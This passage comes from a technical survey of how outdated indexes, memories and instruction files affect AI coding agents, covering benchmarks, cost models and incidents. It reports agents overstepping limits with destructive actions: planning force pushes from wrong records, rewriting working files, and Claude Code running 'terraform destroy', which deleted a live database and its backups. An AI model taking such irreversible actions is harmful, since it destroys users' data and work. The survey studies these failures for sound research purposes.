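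The second half of Xu and Wu's sentence, which asks the agent to report each inconsistency, is useful whether the file or the code is right. With the full sentence, Codex went from reporting the conflict in 2 of 80 runs to reporting it in all of them. Someone who knows about the migration can then fix whichever is wrong. A team could ask for the report without giving the code precedence, but Xu and Wu tested the two halves only together, and an agent that follows the file before reporting the conflict will already have written code based on the file.

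Asking before writing would avoid that, but agents differ greatly in whether they stop to ask. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a task required, Claude Opus said in all 8 runs that it couldn't proceed, while GPT-5 in Codex produced a finished change based on guesses every time. An agent with a stale instruction has even less reason to stop than those agents did, because it already has an answer.

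## What repository-level benchmarks can show

Researchers studying how agents handle stale information had to plant it or take known cases from real projects. Standard benchmarks for coding agents are little help because they start every task with stored copies that match the code. Some newer benchmarks let the code or the agent's memory change over time, but they mostly measure something other than staleness.

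### A frozen commit, an issue and hidden tests

SWE-bench (2023) set the pattern for later repository-level benchmarks. Each task comes from a real GitHub issue that developers have since fixed. The agent gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent broke anything. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

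The clinic's Madrid bug would make a typical task. The snapshot would contain the faulty line in `jobs/reminders.py`, and the patients' complaint would be the issue. A hidden test would check that Madrid's reminders go out 24 hours ahead, and older tests would check that London's still do.

A benchmark that gives agents a fixed snapshot of a repository can't show how an outdated index affects them. An agent whose index updates after every commit and an agent whose index never updates would both build their index from the snapshot at the start. No commits arrive afterwards, so both indexes match the code. The snapshot may contain a comment that was already outdated, but nothing in the task identifies it.

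A long task can test whether an agent keeps up with its own changes to the code, but not with another developer's. In one such task that Xu and colleagues describe, MemTrace saved a record about a test file, and the agent changed that file some 16,000 logged events later.

An agent working on a frozen copy of the code can also find the developers' later fixes on the web. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their agent solved 93% of 344 SWE-bench tasks with unrestricted web access, often by finding the published fix. When they blocked such sources, it solved 73%. A high score can therefore depend on information newer than the code.

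Grading only the final patch doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. If an agent follows an outdated path, runs a command that tests nothing, then notices the mistake and recovers, it will score the same as an agent that went straight to the fix.

Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, found a similar problem when testing an index. Shi made 150 edits to copies of a Go project and queried the index repeatedly after each one until it caught up. The index was correct in the end every time, but two of the earliest answers were wrong. One combined a function's new text with a link to a function that the edit had renamed, which had never been the state of the code. It came within a millisecond of the edit, and the first correct answer followed about three quarters of a second later. In a separate renaming test, two other tools gave mixed answers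 in all 30 of their trials before they caught up, and checking only the final state would have missed the errors in both tests.

### Benchmarks that let time pass

Five newer benchmarks span some period of time. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges 273 SWE-bench tasks into eight sequences, one per repository. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, each covering the work between two releases of a Python project. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has agents build on their own earlier work through 98 connected tasks. MemDev-Bench and *VibeMemBench* (2026) test memories from earlier tasks in the same repository.

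| Benchmark | What changes between tasks | What the agent carries over | What the benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-CL | The repository resets to each task's own commit | Memories of earlier attempts | Tests passed, forgetting, and transfer between tasks |
| SWE-EVO | Each task starts from a separate release | Nothing | Tests passed at the end |
| SWE-Milestone | The code grows as the agent works | The code it wrote, including its bugs | New tests fixed and old tests broken |
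| MemDev-Bench | Each task restores the repository to its own date | Memories from earlier tasks | Tests passed, gains and losses against no memory, and effort |
| VibeMemBench | Each task has its own snapshot | One record from earlier tasks | Tests passed and effort, compared with no memory |

In SWE-Bench-CL, an agent's memories can go out of date as the repository changes, but the benchmark's forgetting score could penalise an agent for updating them. The score measures how much worse an agent does on earlier tasks after it has worked through later ones. For example, an agent might learn that `parse_time` takes one argument and later correct the memory to two. A retest of the earlier task would restore the old code, where the corrected memory is wrong, so the score might count the correction as forgetting. The trial runs don't show how much this matters. Agents generally solved fewer than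 8.5% of tasks, with or without memory, because of problems with the test software, and Joshi and colleagues drew no conclusion from the results.

The average SWE-EVO task involves changes to 21 files. In the original results, the model GLM-4.7 had the highest score, 39.6%, in one harness but scored 4.2% in another. Agents with MemTrace have since reached about 70%. During a task, only the agent changes the code. The benchmark grades just the finished code, so a low score could come from outdated knowledge, a misread release note or a weak harness.

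SWE-Milestone gives more detail on what went wrong. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed. Precision compares those fixes with the old tests that it broke:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}.$$

The score for a task is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If an agent fixes eight of ten tests and breaks four old ones, its recall is 0.80, its precision is 9/13, or 0.69, and its score is 0.74. SWE-bench would count the task as a failure. SWE-EVO's measure of partial progress would also be zero, because it allows no broken tests.

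Agents using models from early 2026 scored over 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but no more than 38% when they had to build on their own code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21% on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate while the bugs they had introduced accumulated.

The fall is large, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to accumulated errors in the code. An agent can have fully current knowledge of a program it has already broken. To separate the effects of accumulated errors from those of outdated knowledge, a researcher could give the same broken code to one agent that remembers the earlier tasks and one that doesn't. According to Chen and colleagues, another benchmark, ChainSWE, includes a comparison of this kind.

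### What MemDev-Bench found about harmful memories

MemDev-Bench comes closer to the question of whether old knowledge does harm. It has 555 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, along with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same repositories. Engineers checked how much each earlier task would help with the later one. The experiments used 344 of the main tasks, with Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

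1. The agent works through the earlier tasks in date order, each in the repository as it stood at the time.
2. A memory system saves what it considers useful.
3. The researchers freeze the memory, so that nothing from the main task can enter it.
4. The agent attempts the main task three times with the memory. Three other attempts without memory serve as the comparison.

For each task, the researchers paired every attempt without memory with every attempt with it, giving nine pairs. Rescue is the share of pairs in which only the attempt with memory succeeded, and Harm is the share in which only the attempt without memory did. With $k$ successes without memory and $m$ with it,

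$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{(3-k)\,m}{9}, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{k\,(3-m)}{9}.$$

Rescue minus Harm equals the change in success rate. Neither figure alone shows what memory caused. If an agent succeeds in two of every three attempts under both conditions, Rescue and Harm are both 22%, even if memory had no effect.

The tests included 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved. The table averages the results of five memory systems.

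| Tasks | Earlier tasks in memory | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Rescue | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Related only | 35.3% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Usually failed | Related and unrelated | 35.3% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| Usually failed | Longer history | 35.3% | 40.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Usually solved | Related only | 94.0% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Usually solved | Related and unrelated | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
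| Usually solved | Longer history | 94.0% | 93.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

Memory helped on the harder tasks and made little difference on the easier ones. Adding unrelated tasks seemed to increase Harm slightly, but the margins of error are much larger than the increase.

In a wider test of 29 other memory systems, the agent solved more tasks with 22 of them than it did without memory. However, each system had only one run, and the agent usually failed 120 of the 150 tasks, so scores had much more room to rise than to fall.

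Chen and colleagues looked for failures caused by memory in 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. They read the failed attempts with memory and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistaken decision or edit. That is about 3% of the 3,420 attempts at these tasks implied by the design (five systems, three kinds of history and three attempts each).

In these 115 attempts, the agents tended to treat the memory as a solution without reassessing whether it fitted the current task. The paper doesn't count how many attempts skipped that step, but it sorts the failures into four overlapping patterns. The most common was applying an earlier solution to the wrong component or stage of the program, in many cases after finding the right file. Two others were using a memory based on an assumption that wasn't true of the current task, and changing more than the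 task needed. The least common was sticking with an edit despite evidence against it.

Only some of these failures could involve stale memories. A mistaken assumption may come from a change in the code, or from an accurate memory of one component that never applied to the one the agent is working on. The earlier tasks date from less than a day to several years before the main one, but tasks with older histories differ in many other ways, so simply comparing old and recent memories wouldn't isolate the effect of age.

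### VibeMemBench's matched comparison

VibeMemBench also runs the same agent on the same task with and without memory, but the memory is a single record that the agent receives at the start. The benchmark has 111 tasks from 90 repositories. The researchers kept a task only if some record from the repository's history helped a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve it more often. They then gave that record to five other models, with four attempts per task.

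Four of the five models solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more with the record, and the fifth solved the same share with or without it. All five differences are within the margin of error. Irrelevant text slightly lowered the scores of the three models that received it, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gains.

The researchers then had four memory systems select a record themselves. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, agents did no better than they did without memory. The only drop larger than its margin of error was 5.5 points, for the model GLM-5 with the system Mem0. With 12 comparisons, one such drop could be due to chance.

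Most of the harm seems to come from how the systems write their records. In 69% of the 231 cases where memory led to fewer successes, the system had found relevant history but left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript. On one task from aiohttp, a Python networking library, a 334-line record reduced a model's successes from four out of four to none, while another system's one-line record didn't reduce them at all. Deleting random lines from long records helped almost as much as deleting lines that looked like instructions, which suggests that length itself was a problem.

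None of the benchmark's failure categories covers an outdated record. The benchmark is also unsuitable for measuring how common stale memories are, because it includes only tasks that come with a record that has already proved useful.

### Old library versions in the model's weights

Some benchmarks test the knowledge in a model's weights, which a new snapshot of the codebase can't update. In GitChameleon, a model has to write Python code for a stated version of a library, and tests run the code under that version. RustEvo covers functions that changed between versions of Rust libraries.

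Libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, so these benchmarks don't need staged edits. But a failed test doesn't show that the model's knowledge was stale, because the model may never have learned the function in any version. To tell the difference, a researcher could run the failed answer under the older version of the library. If it works there, the model probably learned the old function. A coding agent could also open the installed library and read the current definition, so a model's score without tools overstates the problem for agents. The tests also become less useful over time, since the next model's training data may include the new version.

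### A test that would isolate staleness

A benchmark for staleness should keep the task and the code fixed and vary only the age of the stored copy. Weng and colleagues did this on a small scale, with function definitions that were one commit old. The same approach could work for full agents and older copies:

1. Choose a task with hidden tests, and put the repository at the commit just before the fix.
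2. Make three copies of the same kind by the same method, one from that commit and the others from 10 and 100 commits earlier. For an index, this means running the same software each time. For memories, an agent would explore each version with the same prompt.
3. Run the same agent several times with each copy and several times with none. Keep the model, tools and budget the same, and block access to the published fix.
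4. Record when the code that the task depends on last changed.

The last step shows which copies are actually stale for a given task. Suppose the task depends on `parse_time`:

| Last change to `parse_time` | Copy from the current commit | Copy from 10 commits earlier | Copy from 100 commits earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 commits ago | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 50 commits ago | Correct | Correct | Stale |
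| 5 commits ago | Correct | Stale | Stale |

If agents do worse with the oldest copy only in the lower two rows, the stale function is the likely cause. If they also do worse in the top row, something else about the old copy, such as missing files, is the cause. A function that developers added 50 commits ago needs a separate category, because the oldest copy would lack it.

The hidden tests show whether the agent solved the task. A second check should look for the outdated call or convention in the finished code, since code that contains it may still pass the tests. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) makes a similar distinction for facts about the world, such as which team a cyclist rides for. It counts an answer as stale if it gives an earlier team and as a miss if it is about something else.

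Murshed's results also show why a benchmark should measure the agent's work rather than the quality of its search results. Two methods of storing facts returned the same top result for all 468 questions, but a model that read the full results was 65.6 points more accurate with one method than with the other. The worse method also returned outdated versions of facts lower in its results.

A log of the agent's path should record whether the agent used the copy, when it first opened the current source, how many steps it took to recover from a mistake, and what each check examined. A test command should count as a check only if it ran at least one test.

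**Harm.** The tests that the agent broke and the unrelated files that it rewrote both belong here. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, recommend that studies of agents that learn from experience report such regressions alongside the gains. The old copy needs two comparisons. If $s_{100}$ is the share of tasks solved with the oldest copy, $s_0$ the share with a current one and $s_{\text{none}}$ the share with no copy, then

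$$\text{loss from age} = s_0 - s_{100}, \qquad \text{value of the old copy} = s_{100} - s_{\text{none}}.$$

Suppose agents solve 60% of tasks with no copy, 70% with a current copy and 64% with the oldest copy. The oldest copy is six percentage points worse than a current one but four points better than none, so the team should update it if it can and otherwise keep it. If agents solve only 55% with the oldest copy, deleting it would be better than leaving it as it is.

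Such a test would need many runs. VibeMemBench, with 111 tasks and four attempts at each, had margins of error of about ±4 to 6 points. Halving them would take roughly 440 tasks. Attempting each task four times with each of the three copies and four times with none would take about 7,000 runs for each kind of copy. Choosing mostly tasks that depend on recently changed code would make the effect larger and easier to detect, but also make stale copies look more common than they are. To estimate the harm in ordinary work, a team would also have to count how many of its own tasks depend on code that has changed since its copies were made.

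## Does stored knowledge repay its cost?

A full test with stored copies of several ages would take thousands of runs. Researchers and vendors have often done the half that is much easier, comparing agents given a stored copy with agents given none. These comparisons measure the benefit of a good copy but mostly omit the harm from a stale one.

### Cursor's gains in tests and in live use

The best-known figure in favour of an index comes from a study published in November 2025 by Cursor, which was selling one at the time and has since begun winding it down. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain tested agents on codebase questions with known answers. Agents that could search Cursor's embedding index as well as use grep were 12.5% more accurate on average, with gains of 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. These gains are relative, as Rogut points out in *RAG is dead,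 right??* (2026), so a 12.5% gain would raise an agent from 60% of questions correct to 67.5%.

The effects in live use were much smaller. Cursor gave some users' agents the index and left others with ordinary search tools. Users with the index kept 0.3% more of the code that agents wrote, or 2.6% more in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Users without it sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. Heule and colleagues explain that many requests need no search, which dilutes the effect. An advantage of the live test over the question set is that it ran on code people were changing, with an index that lagged slightly behind, so its results include any harm from ordinary staleness.

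*Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) measured what Claude Code read on 50 tasks, with and without a semantic search tool similar to Cursor's. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which hosts Cursor's index. Of the files that plain Claude Code opened, human annotators had marked 65% as necessary. Adding the search tool and limiting each read to 50 lines raised this to 87%, although the limit alone raised it to about 80%. Plain Claude Code still found the largest share of the necessary files because it reads so widely. When an agent has to update every caller of a function, missing a file does more damage than opening a few unnecessary ones.

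### One agent with its index on and off

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They work for SuperAGI, whose agent, SuperCoder, has an index that combines text search, embeddings and a call graph. They gave SuperCoder 91 tasks from two benchmarks, three times each, with and without the index. They also ran OpenCode, an open-source agent that relies on text search. All three setups used Claude Opus 4.7.

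| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Attempts with a correct file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Average turns per attempt | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The gain from switching the index on is very unlikely to be due to chance. But SuperCoder without its index found the right files far less often than OpenCode did, so it is a weak example of live search. For a team choosing between an index and live search, the more relevant comparison is the gap between 50.4% and 45.3%, which could be due to chance. The costs cover only the agent's calls to the model, not building and hosting the index.

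An index added to an existing agent may help even less. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeGraph, a tool made by others, by adding it to Claude Code and to Mini-SWE-Agent run with three different models. Each of these four setups attempted two sets of tasks, giving eight cases. Success rates changed little in most of them. Cost never fell by more than the normal variation between runs, and in four cases it clearly rose, by 8% to 28%.

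The index reduced repeated reading in Claude Code by more than 75%, but each answer from CodeGraph was 8 to 17 times as long as the result of an ordinary search or file read. Claude Code also stopped handing searches to subagents that ran on a cheaper model, so about the same amount of text went through a model that cost three times as much. In three of the six cases with Mini-SWE-Agent, the agent kept doing its usual searches and added CodeGraph queries to them.

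Hu and colleagues saved more by adding seven general rules to the agents' standing instructions, such as reusing what the agent has already read and rerunning tests only after a change or new evidence. Costs fell by 8% to 42% in six of the eight cases, and success fell slightly in one. Changes to the code can't make these rules outdated because they contain no facts about a particular repository.

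Agents may also ignore an index. In a pilot on 20 tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that agents seldom used an optional call-graph tool and relied on grep instead. The paper's remedy is to write the links between functions into the code as comments, where a text search will find them. However, the comments would be another stored copy of this information to maintain.

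### Nine Kubernetes bugs

The CNCF test, which InfoQ's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Kubernetes* (2026) attributes to Brandon Foley, avoided this problem by requiring agents that had an index to query it before proposing a fix. Foley gave agents only the bug reports for nine bugs that Kubernetes developers were fixing at the time. In one setup, agents could see only search results from an index of the current code. In another, they had to start with the index and could then open files. In the third, they had only the files.

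| Average per bug | Index only | Index, then files | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 76 seconds | 145 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Calls to the model | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Tokens processed | 187,000 | 264,000 | 189,000 |

The agent with only the index was fastest because it had no files to explore, but it processed about as many tokens as the agent with only files. The combined setup processed the most tokens because it made the most calls, and each call resends the conversation so far.

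No setup was best on every bug. The agent with only the index corrected one of two sorting functions and missed the other. On another bug, the compulsory search led an agent to the right part of the program before it started writing. All three missed required changes in the fix that involved the most code, but did well when the bug report named the file and function. Nine bugs are too few to rank the methods, but the test suggests that finding code is only part of the difficulty, because agents often found the right place, fixed the obvious fault and stopped.

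### CodeNib's 200 repairs

Yu and colleagues tested CodeNib on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used Mini-SWE-Agent with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stopped each attempt once it had cost one dollar. Agents started with one of five kinds of context:

| What the agent received at the start | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the issue, so it had to search for itself | 66 |
| Aider's map of the repository | 56 |
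| Code found by text search | 63 |
| Code found by CodeNib's embedding search | 69 |
| The same code, removed after the agent first read a source file | 79 |

Agents that received nothing submitted 81 patches and agents in the last group submitted 98, but about 81% of the patches were correct in each group. Removing the suggested code left less text to resend, so each later step cost less. Agents could take more steps before they ran out of money, and more of them finished. When the researchers doubled the budget on the 108 tasks that didn't come from Django, the last group repaired 50 and the agents without suggestions repaired 46.

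The difference between 79 and 66 is fairly good evidence but not conclusive. The last group repaired 22 tasks that the agents without suggestions did not, while the reverse happened 9 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. But 92 of the 200 tasks came from Django, and when the researchers treated tasks from the same repository as related, the margin of error for the difference included zero.

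Aider's map was built from current code, yet agents with it repaired ten fewer tasks than agents with nothing. So even an accurate copy can be worse than none when it uses up a limited budget. Removing the suggested code avoids much of that use. It should also limit the harm from a stale index, since the agent uses the old text only to choose a file and then works from the file itself. The experiment didn't test this, because each index matched its task's code.

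The one-dollar limit didn't include preparation. CodeNib took an average of 149 seconds per task to build and load what it needed, almost as long as the agents then spent working. If 20 tasks shared that preparation, it would add about 7.5 seconds to each. Tasks can share it only if the code stays the same between them or the updates are correct, and many of CodeNib's graph updates didn't match a rebuild.

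### Three studies of instruction files

An instruction file needs no index, but the agent has to process it in every session. Three studies compared agents with and without such a file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex recreate small changes from real projects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested files written by developers and files generated by agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used fewer tasks but repeated each one and examined why agents failed.

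| | Lulla and colleagues | Gloaguen and colleagues | Khatri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 124 | 138 with developers' files, 300 more with only generated files | 17 |
| Agents | Codex | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Claude Code, Codex |
| Effect on success | Not measured | Developers' files: up 2.4 points. Generated files: down 0.5 and 2 points. All could be chance | None detected |
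| Effect on effort | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6% | Cost up by as much as 19% with developers' files and 20% to 23% on average with generated ones | Mostly unchanged |

The studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens but not whether the code was correct. The drop in output tokens is a poor guide to total cost because most tokens are input. Median total token use rose by 1.3%, so the file saved time in the typical run without reducing the amount of text the model processed.

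The instructions themselves also affect the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the files' instructions, using the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With an instruction file, agents also ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs without reliably solving more tasks. Removing the testing advice from generated files cut the average cost on one benchmark from $0.47 to $0.37 and had no measurable effect on success.

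Advice about testing can also save time. One of Khatri's three projects had a file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks in one project, and there was no such saving with Codex.

Much of the files' content may duplicate other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documents and examples, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points. That fits the experience of developers who see an improvement after adding a file to a project with little documentation.

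Another explanation for the disagreement, from Khatri, is that an instruction file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 had mixed results for exactly one agent. This could explain why studies disagree about success, which Lulla and colleagues didn't measure. Some of the disagreement about effort remains unexplained, because Codex took slightly more steps with developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, from projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and purpose. Either restriction might account for the difference.

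These results don't show that instruction files are useless. Khatri looked at attempts that failed by only a few tests and found that the agents lacked skill rather than facts. In one, the agent should have written code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure, and no ordinary instruction file would have helped with that. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, since detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

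Tests also miss whether code follows a project's conventions, which is the main thing a team writes instructions for. An instruction file might make agents follow those conventions perfectly without changing the success rate.

### Most of the copies were fresh

| Study | Who ran it | Did they make or sell what they tested? | State of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heule and colleagues | Cursor | Yes, sold it | Live test: an index in daily use |
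| Rogut | turbopuffer | Yes, sells the database | Apparently built for the test |
| Bhola and colleagues | SuperAGI | Yes, ships the index | New for each task |
| Hu and colleagues | Purdue University | No | Apparently built from each task's code |
| CNCF | Brandon Foley | Apparently not | Built from the current code |
| Yu and colleagues | University researchers | Yes, built it and released the code | New for each task |
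| Lulla and colleagues | Four universities | No | File from the commit before each change |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai | No | File from, or generated from, the code before each change |
| Khatri | Independent researcher | No | Each project's own file |

The developers' instruction files may have contained a few stale lines, but none of these studies checked for them. Apart from Cursor's live test, the comparisons therefore mostly measure the benefit of stored knowledge that is up to date. Research on memories has a similar gap. Copilot's trial compared agents that had memories and were told to check them against agents that had no memories, and MemDev-Bench used older memories but didn't count how many were stale.

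### The share of stale copies at which the benefit disappears

A team can estimate the missing part. Let $G$ be the average saving per task from a correct copy, $L$ the average loss from a stale one, both compared with having no copy, and $s$ the share of uses in which the copy is stale. The average gain per task is

$$(1-s)\,G - s\,L,$$

which is zero when

$$s = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct note saves the clinic's agent 4 minutes and a stale one adds 12 minutes of work. The notes stop saving time overall when $4/(4+12)$, or 25%, of uses involve a stale note. If maintaining the notes also takes one minute per task, that limit falls to $(4-1)/(4+12)$, or about 19%.

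The stale share has to be a share of uses rather than of notes. If 1% of the notes are stale but they describe the module everybody is working on, agents may use them in far more than 1% of tasks.

Two experiments described earlier give a rough idea of real values. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, a correct written standard raised the share of good choices by 67 percentage points compared with having no standard, and a bad one lowered it by 33. If every choice counts equally, written standards are worth having until about two thirds of them are wrong. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' tests, a correct test command saved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about two tool calls and a stale one added none, so by that measure even a command that is usually stale is worth keeping. Both results favour stored knowledge, but counts of choices and tool calls don't capture the rare mistake that takes days to repair.

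### How one rare, severe loss changes the answer

Suppose that one stale use in 500 leads to a serious accident. An agent saves a note that nothing uses a certain table in the clinic's database, which is true at the time. Later, another agent relies on the note and deletes the table, and staff spend 200 hours reconstructing appointments. That is 12,000 minutes, or 24 minutes for each of the 500 stale uses. The average loss per stale use rises from 12 minutes to 36, and the limit falls from 25% to $4/(4+36)$, or 10%.

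The next table applies both versions to notes with a fixed lifetime. It uses the stale shares calculated earlier for sources that change about every 100 days or about every 10 days.

| Source and lifetime of the note | Share stale | Minutes gained per task, ordinary losses only | Minutes gained per task, with the rare accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every 100 days, replaced after 28 days | 13% | +1.9 | −1.2 |
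| Changes every 10 days, replaced after 1 day | 5% | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Changes every 10 days, replaced after 7 days | 28% | −0.5 | −7.2 |
| Changes every 10 days, replaced after 28 days | 66% | −6.6 | −22.4 |

In the first row, the risk of the accident changes the note's average effect from a gain to a loss, and a trial of 1,000 tasks would probably not reveal it. Agents would use a stale note about 130 times in those tasks, and the chance that none of those uses causes the accident is $0.998^{130}$, or about 77%. In that case, the team would measure a gain of nearly two minutes per task and keep a system that loses more than a minute per task in the long run. None of the studies above ran long enough, or with enough stale copies, to detect a loss this rare.

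Checking changes the result again. Suppose a check takes half a minute and catches nine stale notes in ten, after which the agent works as if it had no note. In the first row, the average gain becomes

$$0.87 \times 4 \;-\; 0.13 \times 0.1 \times 36 \;-\; 0.5 \;\approx\; 2.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

This assumes that the check catches dangerous notes as often as harmless ones. If it misses a larger share of the dangerous ones, the clinic could forbid the agent from deleting data on the basis of any note and require it to search the current code for uses of the table first. The remaining notes would then cause only ordinary losses, and their limit would return to 25%.

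## How outdated information leads to unsafe actions

An unsafe action is one that causes loss outside the task or is hard to undo. The clinic's lost table was a hypothetical example, but coding agents have destroyed real databases while they or their users misunderstood the system. Most mistakes in the experiments so far were far less serious. For example, when Codex rewrote working files to match an old instruction, the earlier versions were still in Git.

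### From an old note to deleted bookings

Suppose that before the clinic's Madrid branch opened, developers filled its part of the bookings table with invented patients. An agent saved the note "Madrid contains only test bookings and can be cleared at any time", which was correct. An accident could then happen like this:

1. The source changes. The branch opens, and real patients book appointments.
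2. The copy stays the same. Nobody edits the note, and it cites no line of code whose change would flag it.
3. An agent relies on the copy. A developer asks for fresh test data, and the agent plans to empty Madrid's part of the table first.
4. No check contradicts it. The tests pass because they run on a temporary database.
5. The agent has enough permission to do harm. Its password works on the live database, and it deletes the bookings.

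The chance of an accident is a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

$$\Pr(\text{accident}) = \Pr(\text{stale}) \times \Pr(\text{used}) \times \Pr(\text{not caught}) \times \Pr(\text{permitted}).$$

A safeguard that halves any one of them halves the number of accidents, as long as the others stay the same.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how a single wrong record can affect a coding agent's actions. They gave an agent 150 coding tasks along with saved records about the repository, its environment and the user's settings. In one example, a record describes a branch as unprotected, although the project has since protected it. The agent plans a force push, which replaces the branch's history on the shared server and can discard colleagues' commits. With the record corrected, the agent opens a pull request instead.

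| Condition | Tasks handled correctly and safely | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| All records correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| That record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One record wrong, approval required for actions | 36.0% | 0% |
| One record wrong, StateWise checks and repairs it | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but agents still failed most tasks because they needed the information. Some of the wrong records were never true, so the 42.7% figure measures the effect of false records in general, not just outdated ones. It also doesn't show how often unsafe actions happen in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks where the record mattered.

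Peng and colleagues also looked at 100 real coding sessions. A model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent kept using information that later evidence contradicted, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The 40 include ordinary failures and user corrections, so only some involved unsafe changes.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

The clearest public example of harm from an outdated document comes from Amazon. In March 2026, the company said that one of several recent incidents on its retail website and app involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement doesn't describe the advice or what the engineer did, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool repeated an old instruction accurately or also misread it.

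Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed. Amazon says the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

The Financial Times reported that a briefing note it had seen for a meeting about Amazon's outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" (carried in Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. Amazon denies introducing a rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

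One outage that month lasted six hours and kept shoppers from paying or seeing prices. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. Amazon didn't connect that outage to the wiki in its later statement.

### Incidents with a wrong picture of files or infrastructure

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering. Its founder, Grigorev, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The system ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes all of them.

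1. Grigorev moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. With no list to work from, Terraform began to create a second copy of resources that already existed.
2. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. Claude Code unpacked it, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the live system.
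4. Some duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so Claude Code proposed `terraform destroy`. Grigorev let it run, unaware that the list had changed.

The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS still had a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

The outdated information behind the deletion was the assumption that the current list contained only duplicates, which was correct when the cleanup began but wrong once the agent had unpacked the archive. A harness that checks only for other people's edits would have missed this change, because the agent made it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* attributes the deletion partly to an outdated state file, but that file described the live system well enough for Terraform to find and delete it.

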